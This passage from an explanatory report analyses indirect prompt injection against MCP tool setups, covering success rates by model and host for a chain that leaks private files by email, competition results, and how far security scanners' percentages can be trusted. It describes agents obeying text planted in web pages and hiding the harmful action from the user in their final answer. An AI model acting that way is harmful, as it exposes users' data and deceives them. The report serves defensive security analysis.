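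The formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker, because it assumes that every run is independent. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, measured attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The likely reason for the difference is that attacks succeed quickly in some situations but fail even after a hundred attempts in others.

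The nine-in-ten figure is more useful for deciding whether a combination of tools belongs in a configuration, because a password only has to leak once and an assistant that reads mail or web pages every day gives attackers many chances. The 36% figure is a rate per run, so it is the right one for a single exposure, such as when a company estimates how many of 1,000 employees would lose data if each opened one planted page. Using nine in ten there would make the estimate two and a half times too high.

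### The chain that never worked

The chain that failed combined a web scraper, a Monday.com tool and a Discogs tool. Its ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%, so it may still work.

Zhao and colleagues compare this chain, whose tools had little in common, with the others and conclude that attacks succeed more often when the tools are related. That is plausible, but one failed chain can't show that unrelated tools caused the failure. The Discogs tool writes a folder name, which is an awkward place to put stolen data whatever the other two tools are. A better test would keep the scraper and the Monday.com tool and replace only the Discogs tool with one that sends email.

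Whichever explanation is right, the result is a problem for the risk curves, which treat all configurations with all three roles as equally risky. In the trials, the number of runs in which such sets of tools leaked data ranged from zero to eight out of ten. The random-choice calculation gave ten servers a 21% chance of holding all three confirmed roles. As a rough illustration, if each of those configurations had one path that worked at the average rate of 36%, about 8% of ten-server users would lose data on a single exposure. However, a large configuration often has several paths, so an attacker might find one that works more often.

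Excluding mismatched tools wouldn't lower the counts much, because eight of the nine chains assembled at random from different servers leaked data at least once. Real configurations may also be easier to attack than random ones. People who install servers for one kind of work tend to end up with related tools, which the researchers say makes a chain easier to complete.

### One chain, five hosts and seven model options

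The researchers then kept the same fetch, filesystem and Gmail chain but varied the model and the host. They tested five hosts, three with a chat interface and two that run in a terminal. They wrote the planted text in three styles (a forceful command, a polite request, and Base64, an encoding that disguises text as a string of letters and digits) and tried each style five times.

The table shows the number of successful runs in the three chat hosts, with the three styles combined. Auto was available only in Cursor, and the researchers have no Cursor result for DeepSeek-R1.

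| Model option | Cursor | Cline | Cherry Studio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Cursor Auto | 9 of 15 | – | – | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
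| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted every attempt in the two terminal hosts, so neither leaked anything in its 75 runs. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of host. With identical configuration files and the same planted page, the risk of a leak could be roughly four in five or close to zero depending on the model, and no survey of servers records which model is used.

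Encoding the text roughly halved the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it produced the only success against GPT-4.1. All 30 plain-text attempts against GPT-4.1 in the chat hosts had failed, so those tests alone would have made it look as resistant as GPT-5.

### What zero in 75 can establish

If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in 75 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁷⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4%, so zero failures in 75 runs rules out failure rates above roughly 4% with 95% confidence. A rate just below that limit would still be serious, since 17 exposures at 4% give an even chance of at least one leak.

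The limit applies only to those three texts on that one chain. An attacker can write new text, and for estimating how often new text would succeed, the sample size is three texts rather than 75 runs. Zero successes in three independent samples is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The upper limit for a new text could therefore be anywhere between the original limit and 63%, depending on how similar the text is to those tested.

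More varied attacks in later tests did succeed against both models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could revise their text after seeing each model's response. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final answer.

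Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.0%. This is consistent with its having no failures in 75 runs of the three-server chain, because a model with a 1% failure rate has a 47% chance of that result.

In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

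Across all models, the attack success rate in tool-use scenarios was 4.82%, higher than for coding or for operating a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in one turn, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger. An outsider who publishes a web page has neither advantage. But the average includes many attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so a capable attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

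Attacks on the same two models succeeded much more often under other test conditions. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 13.8% of its attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without additional safeguards, compared with 1.9% with improved safeguards. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection published in October, a language model judged that 26.3% of the attack runs had compromised GPT-5. *INFUSE* covers more kinds of harm than data theft, so it doesn't repeat the three-server test, but it does show that the earlier result of zero in 75 isn't evidence of immunity.

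### Results for 2026 models

The best current models resist planted instructions much better than most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The most useful comparison comes from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both used in their system cards (the safety documents they publish when they release a model). The table combines figures for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

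| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts, comparison for Opus 5 | Within 15 attempts, OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – |
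| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each of the last two columns, so the set of attacks or the test settings probably differed. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be ranked exactly against the Claude models' scores. It is clearly an improvement on Sol's score, since OpenAI's card includes both.

Even on one benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts is about 22 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Claude Opus 5. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to its safety. *INFUSE* supports this. GPT-5.4 had a 12.6% failure rate, about half that of GPT-5, but the small GPT-5-Nano had a rate of only 8.4%. On average, 19.6% of the benchmark's attack runs succeeded.

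Rankings also depend on who writes the attacks. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, Luna was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models (a 2.94% failure rate) and Sol the least (3.77%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The order was reversed under Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra fails only 0.21% of the time in these internal tests. But OpenAI generates the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach to train Astra, so Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably a better guide to how Astra performs against unfamiliar attacks.

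Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks collected in earlier competitions, so a new model can score well on it and still be vulnerable to an attacker who studies that model. Attacks that worked on a weak model may be a poor test of a strong one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model.

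Attack success also depends heavily on the model's environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 later had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, and that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

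For someone whose host runs Claude Opus 5, the chance that one planted text works is probably far below the 36% measured with Cursor's default in 2025. That lowers the estimate for a working attack but doesn't change the count of dangerous combinations, and many users will have weaker or cheaper models. The 2026 results are also an imperfect substitute for repeating the ten chains, because the harmful action in the competition was always related to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important e-mail as read while sorting mail. In a chain that goes from a web page to a private file and then to an outgoing e-mail, the model has to depart further from its task. If relatedness matters as much as Zhao and colleagues believe, such a chain could be harder to complete than the competition's scenarios.

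### The same servers with different settings

Approval prompts and shorter tool lists can lower the chance of theft without removing a server. In the fetch, filesystem and Gmail example, the user could let fetch run automatically but require approval for read_file and send_mail. An attack would then need two mistaken approvals. If a distracted user grants each one 30% of the time, only 9% of attacks that would otherwise have worked get through. Disabling send_mail closes this path and still lets the assistant read the user's mail. However, Zhao and colleagues cite published usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve all actions automatically. They also note that some software flaws let an attacker bypass the prompt. The host can also instruct the model to ask before certain actions. When OpenAI gave its models such a policy in simulated office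 work, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Those tasks tested for mistakes under ambiguous instructions and did not measure resistance to planted text.

### Demonstrations and real victims

The users in these experiments were simulated or had agreed to a test. In an actual incident of this kind, the servers would not be malicious, an outsider would plant the text, the model would combine the tools, and the data would come from someone who had not consented.

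Many known cases meet only some of these conditions. The attack on GitHub's MCP server used a legitimate server and a real product, but it was a demonstration by researchers. The same is true of the other attacks on Willison's list and of Pynt's tests. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of similar demonstrations as proof that indirect injection works on products in everyday use.

Other cases do not meet the first or third condition. The ClawHub skills that Straiker blames for drained cryptocurrency wallets had real victims, but the skills were malicious. The WhatsApp leak in the NSA's guidance relied on a malicious server and was only a demonstration. GitGuardian found working keys that had been exposed, but an attacker could steal them without involving a model.

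None of these cases is a confirmed theft from an unsuspecting user through honest servers alone. But none of these sources was meant to be a record of incidents, so whether such a theft has happened, and how often, remains an open question.

Victims might also not notice the attack, because the assistant still gives them a normal answer. Participants in Gray Swan's competition produced more than 8,000 successful attacks, most of them in scenarios where the model's final answer had to hide what it had done. Someone whose key is stolen this way may discover the misuse weeks later and have no reason to connect it with a web page. An investigator would need the host's record of the conversation, including the text that fetch returned, to establish the cause, because the mail server's log would record only that the user had sent a message.

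## How reliable the scanners and percentages are

Tens of thousands of MCP servers are too many to check by hand, so many published percentages come from scanners, which inspect servers automatically and report suspected risks. The MCPZoo researchers ran eight popular scanners on the 37,288 working servers in their collection for their July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*. Fewer than half of the alerts they reviewed were correct, and most of the scanners missed most of the known vulnerabilities.

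### Eight scanners on the same servers

The researchers chose scanners with more than 200 GitHub stars and ran them with default settings. The table has nine rows because Tencent's A.I.G has two modes, a static one that reads source code and a dynamic one that calls the server's tools. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of known vulnerable servers that the scanner caught.

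| Scanner | Main evidence it uses | Servers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | Source code | 80.04% | 45.53% | 74.29% |
| A.I.G (dynamic) | Results of tool calls | 61.03% | 10.40% | 5.88% |
| Agent-Scan | Tool descriptions | 45.91% | 28.21% | 50.00% |
| A.I.G (static) | Source code | 43.33% | 56.98% | 47.06% |
| mcp-armor | Descriptions, prompts and resources | 40.56% | 20.34% | 19.05% |
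| MCP-Scanner | Tool descriptions | 26.51% | 24.64% | 21.21% |
| nova-proximity | Descriptions, prompts and resources | 8.79% | 52.78% | 0% |
| mcp-gateway | Descriptions and public reputation | 2.60% | 96.88% | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Results of tool calls | 0.54% | 74.03% | 0% |

Of the servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one of the eight scanners, but none were flagged by all eight. Both results are close to what chance would produce. If each scanner had flagged servers at random at its rate in the table, about 99% of the servers would have been flagged at least once. MCPSafetyScanner flagged only 176 servers, so all eight scanners would almost never have flagged the same one. The 96.89% figure is therefore weak evidence about the servers, and running more scanners could only raise it.

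The researchers measured agreement between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of servers both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The average overlap was 15.66%. It was lower for specific risks, at 5.98% for prompt injection and 3.36% for data leakage.

Unequal flag rates explain some of the low overlap between scanners. A scanner that flags 0.54% of servers can't overlap by more than about 0.7% with one that flags 80%, even if the second flags every server the first does. But the best-matched pair, A.I.G's dynamic mode and MCPScan, overlapped by only 47.80%, less than the roughly 53% that random flagging at their two rates would give.

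Scanners can also disagree because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners of agent skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace judged malicious, while another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector raised most of the warnings for skills judged only suspicious. Low agreement therefore doesn't show which scanner is wrong, and finding out requires evidence from outside the scanners.

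### Checking the alerts

MCPZoo sampled 100 servers that at least one scanner had flagged, and two reviewers judged 685 alerts about them by the strict standard described earlier. The average precision was 45.53%.

That average gives all nine rows equal weight, although MCPScan flagged 28,220 servers and mcp-gateway only 971. If the alerts are pooled, 276 of 685 were confirmed, or 40%. Weighting each scanner's precision by the number of servers it flagged gives about 34%, which is a better estimate of how often a randomly chosen flag would be right.

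To measure recall, the researchers took ten vulnerabilities from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and found 38 servers in MCPZoo whose code was older than the fix. The scanners' average recall was 24.17%. MCPScan caught 26 of the 35 vulnerable servers it could be tested on. Almost every mcp-gateway alert was right, but it missed all 35 of the vulnerable servers it was tested on, so high precision alone doesn't make a scanner safe to rely on.

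Even MCPScan's recall is less impressive than it looks, because a scanner that flags 80% of all servers at random should catch about 80% of the vulnerable ones. No scanner's recall exceeded its flag rate by more than about four percentage points. This comparison may be slightly unfair if the recall test required scanners to name the right type of risk, but it provides little evidence that they could pick out the vulnerable servers.

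Scanners have also missed most malicious servers in two tests. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP-Scanner on servers that the researchers had tampered with. It detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and raised false alarms in 16.3% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. The researchers used its offline mode, which only matches text patterns, so the full product may do better. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), an early version of Agent-Scan called mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 malicious servers.

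### Where the errors come from

Some scanners treat a capability as a vulnerability. A tool that runs commands can be dangerous, but reporting every such tool adds no information beyond the tools' descriptions, and the reviewers' standard classes these reports as false positives.

Keyword and pattern matching causes similar mistakes. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for research agents. A scanner reported a critical finding for 11 of the skills, eight of which named something like an API key in their own header. The library's maintainers say the scanner's rules wrongly treat a skill as stealing credentials when it reads its own key to call its own service. They have an interest in defending their skills, but using a key this way is normal.

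Scanners that probe a running server make different errors. They use a language model to invent attacks and judge the results. According to the MCPZoo researchers, these attacks often require an unrealistically powerful attacker, and a scanner may report a risk even when its probe fails. The reviewers rejected 112 of the 125 alerts they checked from A.I.G's dynamic mode.

A scanner that reads only tool descriptions can't detect flaws in the code. For example, a tool described as an image resizer might insert the file name into a shell command without checking it. The two scanners that read source code can find such flaws, and they had above-average recall. But MCPScan can report an unsafe path through the code without checking whether an attacker could use it, and A.I.G's static mode sometimes reports a path that doesn't exist.

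### Correcting a headline figure

Suppose a headline says that 45.91% of MCP servers are risky, based on Agent-Scan. The measured precision gives a simple correction:

1. Agent-Scan flagged 15,199 of the 33,107 servers it analysed, or 45.91%.
2. Reviewers confirmed 22 of its 78 sampled alerts, or 28.21%.
3. Multiplying the two gives 12.95%, so about 13% of servers would have a confirmed problem.

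The 13% is a rough figure. With just 78 alerts, the precision could plausibly be from 19% to 39%, which would put the share of servers between 9% and 18%.

The calculation also applies a per-alert precision to a count of servers. If every flagged server had two alerts, and each alert had an independent 28.21% chance of being correct, about 48% of the flagged servers would have at least one correct alert, and the corrected figure would be 22%. If the correct alerts were concentrated on a few servers, the figure could be below 13%.

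The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the vulnerabilities the scanner missed. Agent-Scan caught half of the known vulnerable servers, so correcting for the misses doubles 13% to 26%. The table shows the results of both corrections for every scanner that caught at least one vulnerable server.

| Scanner | Flagged | After correcting for false alarms | After also correcting for misses |
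|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Scan | 46% | 13% | 26% |
| MCP-Scanner | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| mcp-armor | 41% | 8% | 43% |
| MCPScan | 80% | 36% | 49% |
| A.I.G (static) | 43% | 25% | 52% |
| A.I.G (dynamic) | 61% | 6% | 108% |

The six values in the last column range from 26% to an impossible 108%. They would be roughly equal if the inputs were accurate and all the scanners looked for the same problems. Multiplying by precision is a useful check on a headline percentage, but the data aren't good enough to estimate how many servers are vulnerable.

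Precision also depends on what share of the scanned skills are malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones, so 69% of its flags were right. More than half of the skills in that test were malicious. In a marketplace of 1,000 skills where 5% are malicious, about the share that Straiker reported for ClawHub, the scanner would at the same rates correctly flag about 46 skills and wrongly flag about 523, reducing its precision to 8%.

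### What the scanner study leaves out

The researchers chose the 100 servers in the precision check so that every scanner and risk category was represented. This let them compare scanners but gave unusual alerts more weight than a simple random sample would have. If they couldn't verify an alert, they counted it as unconfirmed, so some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

The recall test rests on even less evidence. Its 38 servers have only ten vulnerabilities between them, so many servers share a flaw and the results are not 38 independent tests. Nine of the ten were coding flaws or leaked credentials, and only one involved prompt injection.

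MCPZoo also leaves out servers that wouldn't start without credentials or other infrastructure, and these probably include many that hold private data. The researchers replaced the scanners' usual language models with one they ran themselves, so results with the usual models could differ.

The biggest limitation for measuring dangerous combinations is that the researchers scanned one server at a time. Agent-Scan is designed to look for combinations. Its issue code TF001 means that an agent has tools for untrusted content, private data and a "public sink", according to Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*. These are almost the same three roles that Zhao and colleagues use.

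The MCPZoo researchers classify TF001 alerts as "data leakage", a category in which Agent-Scan flagged 19.74% of the servers. Agent-Scan's results therefore imply that about a fifth of servers can supply all three roles alone. Zhao and colleagues put the share at 6.8% from descriptions and 0.15% after running the tools. The two sets of servers differ, but a gap this large suggests that Agent-Scan assigns the roles very loosely.

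Agent-Scan's 28.21% precision doesn't show how often its TF001 alerts are right. An alert could correctly identify all three capabilities and still fail the review because the reviewers wanted evidence of an unsafe flow. Invariant Labs' *Toxic Flow Analysis* says the method maps "potential sequences of tool uses", which are actions an agent could take, not tested attacks.

A broad rule for flagging tool combinations can produce warnings too vague to act on. The scan of the research library in *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 findings about groups of skills, and one of them flagged almost every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain. A user can't remove all of those skills and still have a useful library.

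A fair test would run Agent-Scan on complete configurations and then attempt the attacks it predicts. For the fetch, filesystem and Gmail servers, it would check whether the scanner reports the combination, whether planted text can make a model use the three servers to leak a file, and whether the warning goes away when the user removes one server.

### How the denominator changes a result

Even a perfectly accurate scanner can produce a misleading percentage if many servers are never scanned. In *My Credentials, Please*, static analysis flagged 2,818 servers, which is 13.4% of the catalogue but 66% of the servers analysed.

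The analysis returned no result for the other 16,805 servers, so it could have flagged anywhere from 13% to 93% of the catalogue had it covered every server. Using 66% for the whole catalogue assumes that those servers resemble the analysed ones, although whether a server could be analysed depended on its language, registry and ease of installation.

In the same study, the 2,818 servers had 10,304 findings, and one finding in shared code could affect several tools. The researchers ran selected tools and confirmed 150 cases in which a tool went beyond its intended access to files. Dividing 150 by 2,818 wouldn't give the scanner's precision, because the 150 are cases rather than servers and the researchers didn't test every server they had flagged.

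*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed about 640 MCP servers on the public internet over four scans in July and audited 414 of them. Of those, 380, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who may use a service. The share among all the confirmed servers could be anywhere from about 59%, if every unaudited server had OAuth, to about 95%, if none did.

The true figure may well be below 91.8%. Some of the servers that Padilla couldn't audit had refused every request, as a well-protected server might. Padilla also reports testing only servers reachable without authentication, which would over-represent servers without OAuth.

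A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open to anyone, since it may require an API key instead. In one of the four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let visitors use tools without any credential. Both percentages describe access control on remote servers. The survey excluded local servers, such as the filesystem server in the example configuration, and attacks that use indirect prompt injection.

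Researchers can also change the denominator partway through a calculation. *Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to search more than 19,000 MCP repositories. The first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced the list to just over 15,000. The researchers sampled 2,287 of these, had another model filter them, and checked the remaining 438 by hand. They confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample.

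They then applied the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. But the 4.1% is a share of reports, not repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities, in at most 610 repositories. The difference is modest because the repositories averaged less than one report each. With ten reports per repository, the same mistake would give a tenth of the correct number of vulnerabilities.

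An unchecked scanner is often a bigger problem than a small sample. Kumar and colleagues found weaknesses in 86% of 222 repositories. If those repositories were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, but errors in the static-analysis findings could change the figure much more.

### Commercial interest

Security companies can get data that academic researchers lack. Snyk's *Agent Scan* lists the agents, MCP servers and skills installed on a user's machine. With users' permission, a company could collect these lists and measure directly how often the three roles occur together.

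The same companies earn money when customers worry about MCP. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* warns of tool combinations that leak data and promotes Snyk's products as protection. Enkrypt AI scanned more than 1,000 servers with its own scanner and reported that 32% had a critical vulnerability. It then described this as one in three servers "in production", a much broader group than the servers it scanned.

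The incentive may affect a scanner's design as well as its publicity. Developers have a reason to flag too much, because a missed attack can damage the scanner's reputation, while a false alarm takes some of a user's time. But three of the eight scanners in the MCPZoo study flagged fewer than 10% of servers, so the effect isn't universal.

Some companies publish evidence that weakens their own headline findings. Oliveira and Fiser reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, but also reported that only about 4% of the sampled ones were real. VirusTotal (2025) flagged 1,408 MCP repositories and acknowledged that some were researchers' demonstrations or beginners' exercises, but said that many serious problems remained.

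Academic researchers also benefit from striking results, and their numbers can fall just as sharply when someone checks them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the figure fell from 78.5% to 27.2%. A vendor's percentage with published data and a manual check is more trustworthy than an academic one without them.

### Questions to ask about a percentage

- **What does it count?** A share of alerts, tools or servers is not a share of users.
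- **What made something count as exploitable?** The answer could be a word in a description, a full set of capabilities or a successful attack.
- **What happened to the cases that dropped out?** A good study reports how many there were and why, so that a reader can work out the highest and lowest possible results.
- **How many findings did someone check?** The sample should be random, and the reviewers should explain what they accepted as proof.
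- **What did the method miss?** A test on known cases helps, provided that they resemble the problem in question. Coding flaws are a poor test of a scanner for tool combinations.
- **Did the researchers examine whole configurations?** If they scanned servers separately, any figure for combinations depends on an assumption about what people install together.
- **Can an outsider repeat the count?** This matters most when the publisher sells a remedy, because a reader can't otherwise separate the measurement from the marketing.
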